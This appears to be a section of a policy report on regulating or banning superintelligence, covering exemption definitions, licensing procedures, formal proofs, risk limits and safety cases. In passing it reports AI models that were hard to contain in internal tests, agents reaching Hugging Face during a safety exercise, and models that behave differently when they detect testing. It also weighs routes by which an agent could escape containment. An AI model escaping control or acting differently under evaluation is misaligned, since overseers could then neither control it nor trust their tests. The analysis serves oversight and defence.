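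Autonomy is the part that a developer can most easily change after approval. A customer can turn a question-answering model into an agent with a short program that feeds the model's output back to it and lets it use a browser, so a company could sell the passive model and let customers add the program. The company could also keep the agent and have an employee click "approve" after every step, which would make the agent less autonomous on paper. A sound test would measure how autonomous a system could become with modest effort. Most capable general models would lose the exemption under that test, because little apart from the missing program keeps them passive.

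The law would also need a way to measure "strong" and "weak". Without one, officials would have to decide much the same question under Aguirre's three words as under "narrow", although they would at least know what to look at. A model with little autonomy could still help human researchers build a superintelligence if it were good enough at AI research, so a ban would probably have to treat that ability separately.

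### Approved techniques and official lists

MIRI's treaty would also control how developers train models. The Coalition Technical Body would keep a whitelist of approved AI methods, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only those methods. Methods include model architectures, training algorithms, and ways of selecting or generating data. Inspectors would check the training code before the run began.

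The whitelist would stop a developer from using an untested algorithm that gets much more capability from a permitted amount of compute. Inspectors can also check code more objectively than a statement of purpose. But the list doesn't restrict what a developer builds with approved methods, so a protein model and a hacking model could use the same ones. It doesn't cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, where someone might first develop a new method, or techniques such as prompting that don't change a trained model's parameters. It would also delay a harmless weather model whose designers had invented something new. A developer could try to present a new algorithm as a combination of approved ones, and inspectors would have to decide when a combination counts as a new method.

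A list lets officials fill gaps without reopening the treaty, so it matters who can change the list. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China make up the founding Executive Council, and either can veto a carve-out. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of MIRI's draft published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence, instead requires a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council, so ten countries could create an exemption over American and Chinese objections. Its articles on definitions and training contain no whitelist. Under those articles, a reported training run is approved if the treaty agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period without limit.

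EU lawmakers made it harder to loosen Article 6(3) than to tighten it. The European Commission may add or modify a condition for exemption if there is concrete and reliable evidence that the law covers systems that pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection. The drafters of a ban could copy these rules, though for superintelligence they might not want to wait for concrete evidence of danger before removing an exemption.

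### Who decides that a product fits

Under Article 6(3), the maker decides whether its system is exempt. It must write down its assessment before putting the system on the market, show it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission first proposed dropping the registration duty in the 2026 amendments, but Parliament and the member states refused, according to the law firm Cooley. The final regulation shortens the registration form but keeps the duty, describing registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

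American food law shows what can happen when companies have no duty to tell the regulator that they are using an exemption. Since 1958, a company that wants to put a new additive in food has needed FDA approval, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe for its intended use. Congress had familiar ingredients such as salt and vinegar in mind, but a company may decide for itself that a new substance qualifies, without telling the FDA. A 2013 study by Neltner and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* examined 451 notices that companies had sent to the agency voluntarily. In every case the safety assessment came from an employee of the manufacturer, an employee of a consulting firm it had chosen, or a panel that the manufacturer or a consulting firm had picked.

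In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore ending this self-approval, and the agency then added a rule to its agenda that would make notices mandatory. Such a rule would bring food regulation closer to the EU's approach to AI, in which makers still judge their own products but the authorities at least know the products exist.

A ban should probably at least require developers who claim an exemption to register. Suppose 5,000 developers claim an exemption and 50 of them do not qualify. Officials who audit 200 systems a year at random would expect to find two of the 50. If the register recorded each system's training compute, the model it was built on and the tools it can use, officials could start with the 200 most worrying entries and might find most of the 50. Without a register, they would not know whom to audit. Developers who expected to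 fail an audit could still stay off the register, so the law would need a penalty for failing to register, separate from any penalty for breaking the ban.

MIRI's treaty leaves less to the developer's judgment than Blackburn's bill does. Researchers can ask the treaty's Research Controls division, before starting a project, whether it is restricted. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve in writing. Under Blackburn's bill, a developer would decide for itself that its product was not a chatbot, and would learn otherwise only if the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general took action. That is too late if the product is dangerous enough for a ban to cover.

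### One protein model under each definition

A hypothetical company trains a model from scratch to design proteins for drug makers, using 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Under MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, this would take sixteen H100 chips about seven months. Through a chat interface, a chemist can ask the model in ordinary English for an enzyme that stays stable at 70°C and receive candidate sequences. Some of the definitions in the table come from laws with other aims, but the table treats each as if lawmakers had borrowed it for a ban.

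| Definition | Is the protein model exempt? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Field of use, in MIRI's treaty | The research probably is; the training run needs approval | Whether officials have granted a carve-out for such runs |
| Intended purpose, in Article 6(3) | No | It produces specific designs, which is more than procedural or preparatory work |
| Clinical decision software | No | It advises chemists about molecules, not doctors about patients |
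| Blackburn's narrow-purpose exclusion | Unclear | Whether it can answer questions about anything else |
| Measured capability | Probably, if the tests cover AI research; perhaps not, if they cover biological weapons | Which tests the law names |
| Aguirre's three-part test | Yes | Low autonomy, as long as nobody connects it to an automated laboratory |
| Approved techniques | Yes, if the training methods were standard | Whether the developer invented a method |

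Under the actual AI Act, the company would probably not need the Article 6(3) exemption, because protein design is not among the uses listed in Annex III. If drafters copied the exemption's four conditions without that list, they would deny the exemption to a great deal of harmless scientific software.

If the company had started from an existing language model, which is a common way to get a chat interface, spending the same compute on the same product would be illegal instead of subject to approval. MIRI's draft treaty counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, and prohibits post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. The post-training limit is lower because many powerful models are already public, and it is meant to prevent large modifications to them. That concern is reasonable for an old general model with new skills in biology, but it has little to do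 with whether the finished product is narrow.

Drafters also disagree about whether biology should count in a model's favour. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report most models only if training used more than 10^26 FLOP, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The protein model would have exceeded the lower threshold. MIRI's draft is aimed at superintelligence and encourages research on drug discovery, while the order was also meant to reduce the risk of someone designing a pathogen. An exemption from a superintelligence ban should therefore say that it lifts only the ban and leaves any biosecurity rules in place.

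The company could improve its position under Blackburn's definition by replacing the chat box with a form that accepts only a temperature, a target molecule and a few other values. If it also retrained the model on protein data alone, the model itself would be narrower. But if it changed only the interface, an employee or a thief with a copy of the model could still use all its abilities. An inspector would have to test the model without the form to tell which the company had done.

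## How a licence application would proceed

A developer whose system fits no exemption must apply for a licence, and the law must specify when. A licensing body can place a gate, a point that nobody may pass without approval, before training, during training, before the developer's own staff use the finished model, or before anyone outside the company gets access. MIRI's treaty puts its main gate before training.

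### From report to pause order under MIRI's treaty

The company from the last section wants to train its protein model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Article IV(2) of Scher and colleagues' treaty makes states responsible for reporting, so the company would go through its government, which has to notify the Coalition Technical Body before the run starts. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total compute. The technical body's staff can examine the data under supervision, at the training site or through a secure system, with access logs and safeguards against copying. They can ask for any other document about the run, and can refuse permission solely because they didn't get enough access to the data.

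American and Chinese inspectors at the facility then decide whether to sign. Either can withhold approval or demand changes, but neither may remove data or storage devices. The technical body also approves in advance a set of small changes that engineers may make during training, and the state must report each change when they make it. Article IV(2) gives the inspectors no deadline and, apart from the whitelist of techniques, no definite test to apply.

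Once the run is under way, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and for the final model. If it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause until it considers the run safe. The order can cover a whole class of runs, which makes sense if the problem comes from a method that several developers use. Handing over checkpoints increases the risk of theft, because a dangerous model is then stored in two places and could be stolen from either.

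Inspectors may have very little time to react. Sixteen H100 chips would need about seven months for the protein run, but 16,000 at full speed would finish it in about five hours, and could complete the largest run the treaty normally allows, 10^24 FLOP, in under a day. Real runs are slower, but inspectors who looked at checkpoints weekly might see only the finished model. The power to pause a run is therefore much more useful if the approval also limits how many chips the developer may use, or if the run stops automatically at each checkpoint until someone has tested that checkpoint.

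### What reviewers know before and after training

Refusing a training run before it starts costs the developer little, but reviewers have no model to test at that stage and no reliable way to predict its abilities. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that people often learn of an ability only after training, or even after release. Reviewers can test a finished model, but if it is dangerous, someone could already steal it, or it might break out of the test environment. The developer, who may have spent $100 million or more on training, will also argue hard for a licence.

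Proposals to adapt drug and aircraft approval to AI try to reduce this problem by spreading the decision over several approval stages. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the idea of "an FDA for AI" in 2024. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) cites them on how hard it is to list every safety requirement for a technology with such novel risks, but still thinks approval regulation is promising. He sets out a full procedure for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, based mainly on how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft.

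Under Salvador's scheme, the applicant describes the model, its training data, the timetable, and the safety and security measures. It also forecasts the model's test scores at successive checkpoints, with a margin of error. If a developer forecasts that its research agent will solve 30 to 40% of a set of AI research problems halfway through training, and the agent solves 60%, the developer must revise its later forecasts. If the new forecasts are much higher, it must also tighten security. The regulator can stop the run in extreme cases, for example if the model is already among the best in the world after a third of its training and is still improving quickly. Developers have a reason to forecast honestly, because forecasting too low risks a pause and forecasting too high means paying for security they don't need.

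Forecasts turn one large gamble into several smaller ones, but they don't remove the dilemma. Salvador accepts that the available methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly. An accurate forecast shows only that the developer understands how the test score will rise, so a training run can match its forecast and still produce a dangerous model.

While training continues, the regulator draws up the requirements for approval and the applicant plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. Salvador expects this overlap to save time, since frontier training usually takes several months. The applicant then runs the experiments. The regulator repeats some of them, preferably without saying in advance which ones, and can add private tests. It needs full access to the model to do this. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document listing the conditions under which the developer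 may deploy it, and any other deployment is illegal.

Salvador suggests that the scheme might at first require approval only before sale, and add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves. Belfield would start by requiring notice of large training runs. This could later become a requirement for approval, like the one for rocket launches, and approval before release would come last. Belfield's order fits a ban better, because a ban is meant to stop people from creating superintelligence.

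By late 2026 the United States still had no agency to license AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect approval regulation to survive a free-speech challenge in American courts, but think Congress would have to pass a new law to authorise it. They also warn that the normal procedure for making regulations may be too slow for AI.

### Models that stay inside the company

If a developer needs a licence only to release a model, it can build one and use it internally indefinitely without approval. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were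 debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, a law that covered only releases would leave the most capable systems unreviewed. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The models behind the Hugging Face hack were also unreleased.

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) in the U.S. Senate in December 2024. The bill defined deploying a model as giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could have used a model internally without any review.

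Under the bill, a developer that wanted to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would run an official evaluation and send the results to a new AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The office could open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days, and could prohibit deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. It would have to explain a refusal, and the developer could then ask for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison.

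Romney's bill gave the office a power closer to a veto than to licensing. It banned deployment only of models the office had already prohibited, so a developer that had filed its results could apparently release the model while officials were still reading them, unless later regulations imposed a wait. The office also could not require tests for other risks, such as a model resisting human control. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended, about two weeks after Romney introduced it. In 2026, the Sanders-Casar bill and Schiff's MONITOR Act again proposed approval before release.

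A ban could close the gap by requiring a licence for internal use. Salvador does this by counting a company's own trusted staff as one possible setting for deployment. He also says unauthorised deployment, including inside the company, is one of the problems that need much more work before approval regulation can succeed.

The law would have to distinguish testing a model from using it, because someone has to run a model to find out whether it is safe. A training licence could let named employees test the research agent on machines with no internet connection, but forbid them to use it for company code or AI research without a second approval. The conditions would need to cover testing from the first day, because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

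### China's filing system for public services

China already has an approval procedure for generative AI. Article 17 of its 2023 Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). In practice, this category includes all typical public chatbots and image generators, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

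The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in ETO AGORA's collection, direct a provider to first assess its own service and then submit the report when it files. According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, the test materials consist of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 safety risks, at least 500 prompts that the model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should not. The last set catches models that pass the safety questions by refusing almost everything. The authorities then test the model themselves over several rounds.

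Scholars quoted by ChinaTalk disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observation that many firms now only have to register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan writes that regulators began to treat registration more like a licensing regime. The repeated government tests support Sheehan, at least for large models, because a provider effectively needs a licence if it cannot launch until officials are satisfied with its model's answers.

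China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reported in its regular notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026. Digital Policy Alert counted 302 at the end of 2024. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed the filing, or about two a day. Applications that call a model already on file go through a lighter registration with local offices, and 955 had done so. The public can check a product's status because providers must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

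These numbers suggest that a state can handle hundreds of AI applications a year. But Chinese officials mostly check the content of a model's output. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that the listed risks include bias and privacy as well as answers about China's political system. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* likewise describes training data preparation as focused on content control. It is much easier to check whether a chatbot refuses a forbidden question than whether a research agent could escape its developer's control, so a licensing body under a ban should not expect to work this fast.

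The Chinese rules have the same gap as the Senate bill. According to the law firm CMS, they do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a model far stronger than any on the register and use it for its own research without filing under these measures.

### Failing and filing again

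Tests of AI systems are noisy, so a developer who is refused a licence may get a different result by trying again. If a dangerous system passes each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system that passes 10% of the time has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts and a 65% chance in ten.

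S.5616 would have been open to this problem. The bill required the office to prioritise requests for another review and did not limit their number. The office also had to explain each refusal and could add technical feedback. Honest developers need that help to fix their models, but others could use it to train theirs just to pass the test. If the dangerous system's chance of passing rose from 10% on the first attempt to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% on the next four, its chance of passing at least once would be 68%.

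The 41% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, for instance because the reviewers change or draw different questions. Repeating an identical test on an unchanged model would add less risk, because the model will probably pass the first time if the test has a blind spot for it, and may keep failing otherwise. But five companies that each submit one such system also have a 41% chance of getting at least one approved, and limits on refiling would not reduce that chance.

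The simplest remedy is to cap the number of attempts. With two attempts, the chance that a dangerous system passes at least once falls to 19%, but a developer who has fixed a problem may have already used both. A licensing body could also make the test stricter. To keep the total chance at 10% over five attempts, it would need a test that dangerous systems pass only about 2% of the time, and more of the safe systems would probably fail it too.

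Requiring two different tests also makes it less likely that a dangerous system gets a licence. If such a system has an independent 10% chance of passing each test, it has a 1% chance of passing both, and about a 5% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. But a safe system with a 90% chance of passing each test would have only an 81% chance of passing both. MIRI's two inspectors give similar protection only if they make different mistakes, which is doubtful when both are reading the same code.

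Officials would probably do better to keep every test result on file and judge the whole record. Suppose safe systems pass a test nine times in ten and dangerous ones pass one time in ten. Four failures followed by a pass are then 729 times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one, so officials should not treat the final pass as a success. A developer that had changed its model could ask them to disregard the old failures, but would have to show what it had changed and why that fixed the problem. Without this requirement, a developer could clear its record by renaming the model and training it a little more.

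Developers can also make repeated attempts in private. A company might train twenty versions of a model, try each on its own copy of the official test, and submit only the best. The private government tests Salvador proposes would make this harder, as would a duty to report every internal evaluation. He also proposes agreeing on the experiments before the developer sees the final results, which would stop it from choosing the most flattering ones afterwards.

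### Suspending and revoking a licence

An approved model can become more dangerous without being changed, because someone may invent a better way of connecting it to tools. Salvador would therefore have the regulator and the developer retest approved models with the newest techniques. The developer would also report incidents, and inspectors would visit its sites. If inspectors found that the developer had broken the conditions of its approval, the regulator could fine it, or suspend or revoke the approval. He points to the FAA, which grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft until inspectors could examine them.

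Developers often retrain a model after release to fix a fault. Salvador would require them to notify the regulator, which would repeat some of the tests. The model would normally stay in service during this testing. That is reasonable for a patch to a customer-service chatbot. For a research agent near the limit of a ban, lawmakers might prefer to keep the old version running and hold back the new one until it passes the tests.

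The Senate bill had no procedure for reopening a review decided in the developer's favour. MIRI's treaty is stricter during training. If a state discovers an undeclared run above the thresholds, it must report and halt it. The run can resume only if the technical body approves.

Because revoking a licence does not delete copies of the model, the licence could require the developer to keep the model in named data centres and serve customers from there. The regulator could then shut the model down by ordering those data centres to stop running it.

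Developers may also challenge a revocation in court. Mark and Scher advise American regulators to define clearly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A licence could state from the start that officials may suspend it immediately and that the developer will get a hearing within a few weeks, so the model would stay off during the dispute.

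## Proof, risk limits and safety cases as approval tests

Whichever stage of development a licence covers, lawmakers could require a mathematical proof that the system is safe, evidence that its risk is below a numerical limit, or a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that it is safe enough for a stated use. They could also require scientific consensus or similarity to a product already on the market. But experts would still need evidence on which to base a consensus, and someone would have had to assess the earlier product.

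### What a formal guarantee consists of

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of methods for building AI with mathematical safety guarantees. The methods need three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world. A safety specification, also mathematical, describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

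Suppose the research agent runs a chemistry laboratory. The world model would cover the pumps, valves, chemicals and ventilation, and how they respond to commands. The specification might require the chance of a toxic gas leak to stay below one in a million per year, and the verifier would have to prove that the agent's commands meet that limit. If the model leaves out a technician whom the agent could persuade to open a valve, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover leaks caused that way.

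Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling very capable AI. They compare their scheme to drug approval, in which a company has to satisfy the FDA's experts before it sells a drug. For AI, chips would enforce compliance by running only programs that carried a proof of it.

Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if no proof exists that a system is safe, there must be some way for it to be unsafe, and a capable enough adversary may find it. They add that an adversary can manipulate evidence but cannot prove a falsehood.

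The theorem supports a weaker claim than this, because it is about the axioms, which may not describe the building accurately. If the axioms leave out the strength of the laboratory door, nobody can prove that a robot arm won't break it, even if the real door is strong enough. If they overstate the door's strength, a system that can break out may still be proved safe.

A large advantage of proof is that a licensing body doesn't have to trust the applicant, because proofs are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for one proof system, MetaMath, that is only 300 lines long. A developer could let an untrusted AI write both the program and the proof, as long as the AI didn't also write the checker.

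Most current AI could not meet the test, though. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They propose using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They concede that this may require an AI as capable as a human, in which case the method might arrive too late. A ban that required proof for approval today would in practice prohibit every large language model, including harmless ones.

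### Finding proofs and specifying harm

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps were writing the verified code and proving that it met its specification. They wanted people, with help from AI, to keep control of the specification.

AI has since become far better at finding proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning. Alpöge released no version for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The Lean community certified the proof the next day. One independent checker took under 28 minutes and another just over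 three, according to *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

A licensing body could therefore check a proof in an afternoon even if none of its staff understood it. Checking that the proof was of the right statement would be much harder. Lean checks only the reasoning, so a valid proof of a wrongly written theorem passes as easily as a proof of the correct one. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that experts still have to compare the formal theorem with the intended one. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because Alpöge used a definition that was already in Lean's mathematical library, where specialists had gone over it many times. No library contains a definition of "does not disempower humanity", and experts would probably not agree on one.

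Even simple requirements can be mistranslated into formal language. A hospital might tell an AI agent never to delete patient records without approval. If someone formalised this as "no delete command comes before an approve command", a single approval in the morning would permit thousands of deletions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying agents' plans, found that automatic translations into formal language usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them may give false assurance. No approach in the survey was sound, complete, scalable, faithful to real-world meaning and compatible with useful work all at once. In one study of agents that handle transactions, blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably result in the agents completing tasks safely.

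Specification now looks like the larger obstacle, although proofs about neural networks are still hard. Nora Ammann directs a programme on mathematical guarantees at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people have to audit those carefully. She also thinks an exact proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. Her programme aims to train a second, more compact mathematical object that would be easier to check and whose validity would imply that the network keeps the grid stable.

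### How much of the world a proof can cover

Tegmark and Omohundro imagined DNA synthesis machines that would operate only with a proof of safety. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of what it does in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated twenty minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, made of two billion atoms. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the demand for such proofs to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

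Supporters of formal methods reply that physicists already know the laws governing ordinary matter, and that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify. The second reply is stronger, because knowing the laws doesn't help much if nobody can compute what they imply for the tens of trillions of cells in a human body. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models with formal guarantees as a research goal, but concedes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

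Designing programs for verification also makes the impossibility result in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (November 2026) less of an obstacle to licensing. The result implies that a licensing body that never approved an unsafe program would have to reject some safe ones. But the body only has to recognise enough useful programs as safe, and developers can write theirs so that the body can verify them.

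Proofs work best on computer systems themselves. Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which formally verified software on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attack by testers. The verified parts included seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that formal verification will secure many of the components around AI, though it won't remove all risk, and that AI coding agents will make verification much cheaper.

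A licence could require a proof about the computers and software that contain the research agent, rather than about the agent itself. The developer might prove that the laboratory's computers accept no command without valid credentials and that their software provides no route to the internet. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the laboratory's computers match those described in the proof. They would also need another way to stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

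ARIA has moved in a similar direction. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees and so build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In late 2025 it cancelled a planned round of machine-learning research. Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it did so because he expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. By May 2026 Ammann thought a timely international consensus on gatekeepers was less likely, and the programme was focusing first on cybersecurity.

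### Risk limits in nuclear power and aviation

A numerical risk limit lets an applicant win approval without proving that nothing can go wrong. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Engineers usually work with a simpler target, a chance of serious core damage no higher than about one in 10,000 per reactor per year. They estimate that chance by drawing fault trees, which break an accident down into smaller failures such as a stuck valve or a broken pump. They then combine the failure rates of these parts, which they know from experience.

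Aviation regulators derived their limit from accident records. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that about 100 different failures could destroy an aircraft, so they concluded that each should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

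Even with long experience, calculated risks can be too low. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima, five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This is only a loose check on the American target because the reactors differed in design and regulation. At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators, which would look almost impossible in a fault tree that assumes generators fail independently.

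The method works poorly for software. Under DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for flight software, developers follow a prescribed process of design and testing, which is stricter for more critical software. The standard does not give software a failure rate, because the committee behind it found no way to estimate one with enough confidence.

Some researchers have nonetheless proposed risk limits for AI. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies define how much risk is acceptable and use that figure mainly to help decide which model capabilities call for stronger safeguards. It argues that estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to decide cases directly. In 2025 Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. His example was the physicist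 Arthur Compton, who recalled that the Manhattan Project would have stopped if the calculated chance of an atomic bomb destroying the planet had been above about three in a million. But AI researchers have nothing for loss of control comparable to the equations Compton's colleagues had for how quickly a fireball loses heat.

### The rule of three

Without such a theory, an applicant has to estimate the risk by testing. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p* and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the applicant needs enough trials that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

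(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. To show that it is probably below one in a million, an applicant needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if the system fails once.

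Three million trials are feasible for short tasks. If each trial takes ten minutes and the developer runs 1,000 copies of the agent at once, the testing takes three weeks. If each trial is a day-long research project, the same number of trials takes more than eight years. Testing against the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, divided among the copies the developer can run.

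A limit of one failure per million tasks may also be too lax. If customers give the agent a billion tasks a year, it can fail about 1,000 times a year and still meet the limit. That may be tolerable if a failure means a ruined experiment, but not if it means the agent escapes.

AI tests also break the assumption that trials are independent. Testers often write a few hundred scenarios and then generate variations on them. Suppose the three million trials are 10,000 variations on each of 300 scenarios. If the system behaves the same way in every variation of a scenario, the applicant has only 300 independent trials and can claim a failure rate below 1%, rather than below one in a million. For weaker correlations, a standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between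 them. With 10,000 variations per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, three million trials count as about 3,000 independent ones, which supports a claimed failure rate below roughly 0.1%.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Nobody knows beforehand what users will ask or which tools they will connect, and attackers look for inputs that make a system fail instead of picking them at random. Models often detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. The failures that worry supporters of a ban are especially hard to sample, since nobody can safely give an agent even one real chance to seize control of something important, let alone three million.

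An applicant might test each safeguard separately and multiply the failure rates, but this is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a harmful action has to get past three safeguards, and each misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only one in a million. About 300 clean trials would support each figure, so the applicant would need 900 trials instead of three million. But if the safeguards all use copies of the same model, one blind spot could defeat them together, as the tsunami did with the generators. If that happens one time in 1,000, the true risk is about 1,000 times the limit.

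When tests cannot determine an agent's annual risk of catastrophe, experts have to estimate it. Suppose four out of five experts put the risk at one in ten million, and the fifth puts it at one in ten. The median estimate is one in ten million, which is within a one-in-a-million limit, but the average is about 2%, or 20,000 times the limit. The application would be approved or rejected depending on which measure is used, so the law should specify the measure before anyone applies.

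A risk limit would suit the chest-scan model much better. Its mistakes are common enough to count, and testers can use scans from the hospitals that will buy it. However, the resulting error rates measure missed tumours, not the danger a ban is meant to prevent.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case can draw on proofs, test results and expert judgment together. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform, where 167 people died in 1988. The operator writes the argument and the regulator looks for holes in it. A small part of a safety case for the research agent might run as follows:

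- Claim: during a one-year trial in one laboratory, the agent will not copy itself to an outside computer.
- Argument: the agent's files can leave only over the network or on a physical device. The network link carries at most one kilobyte per second, so sending the agent's one-terabyte file would take about 32 years. Guards stop anyone from carrying out a device.
- Evidence: a formal proof of the code that limits the link, measurements of its actual speed, the results of a two-week attack by hired hackers, and the guards' search records.

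Reviewers would then challenge each step. They might ask whether the agent could compress the file, persuade a guard, or send an accomplice a short recipe for building something similar. After the Hugging Face hack, they would have good reason to question containment closely. The claim also doesn't cover harm from the text the agent is allowed to send.

This flexibility suits a new technology, because the applicant can address the hazards of its own system instead of filling in a form that officials wrote for another one. It also leaves a lot undecided, because "safe enough" is a standard in Kaplow's sense. Mark and Scher expect approval regulation to require a safety case before development starts, when there is no model to test, so the developer would have to rewrite the case during training.

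People who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved. Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at MIT, warned in 2011 that people asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. An extreme example is the safety case that BAE Systems finished in 2005 for the RAF's Nimrod fleet, which it had manufactured. In September 2006 one of the aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct, a danger that had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

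Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had been "a lamentable job from start to finish". Most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have been the best chance to catch the flaw.

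He recommended keeping safety cases but making them much shorter and calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers. An AI licensing body could go further and pay a second team to write the case against approval. It could also refuse any application that leaves a serious hazard unresolved. Neither measure would help if the reviewers already assumed that the system was safe, as they might well do with a company's fifth model if the first four had caused no trouble.

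### Developers' own risk reports

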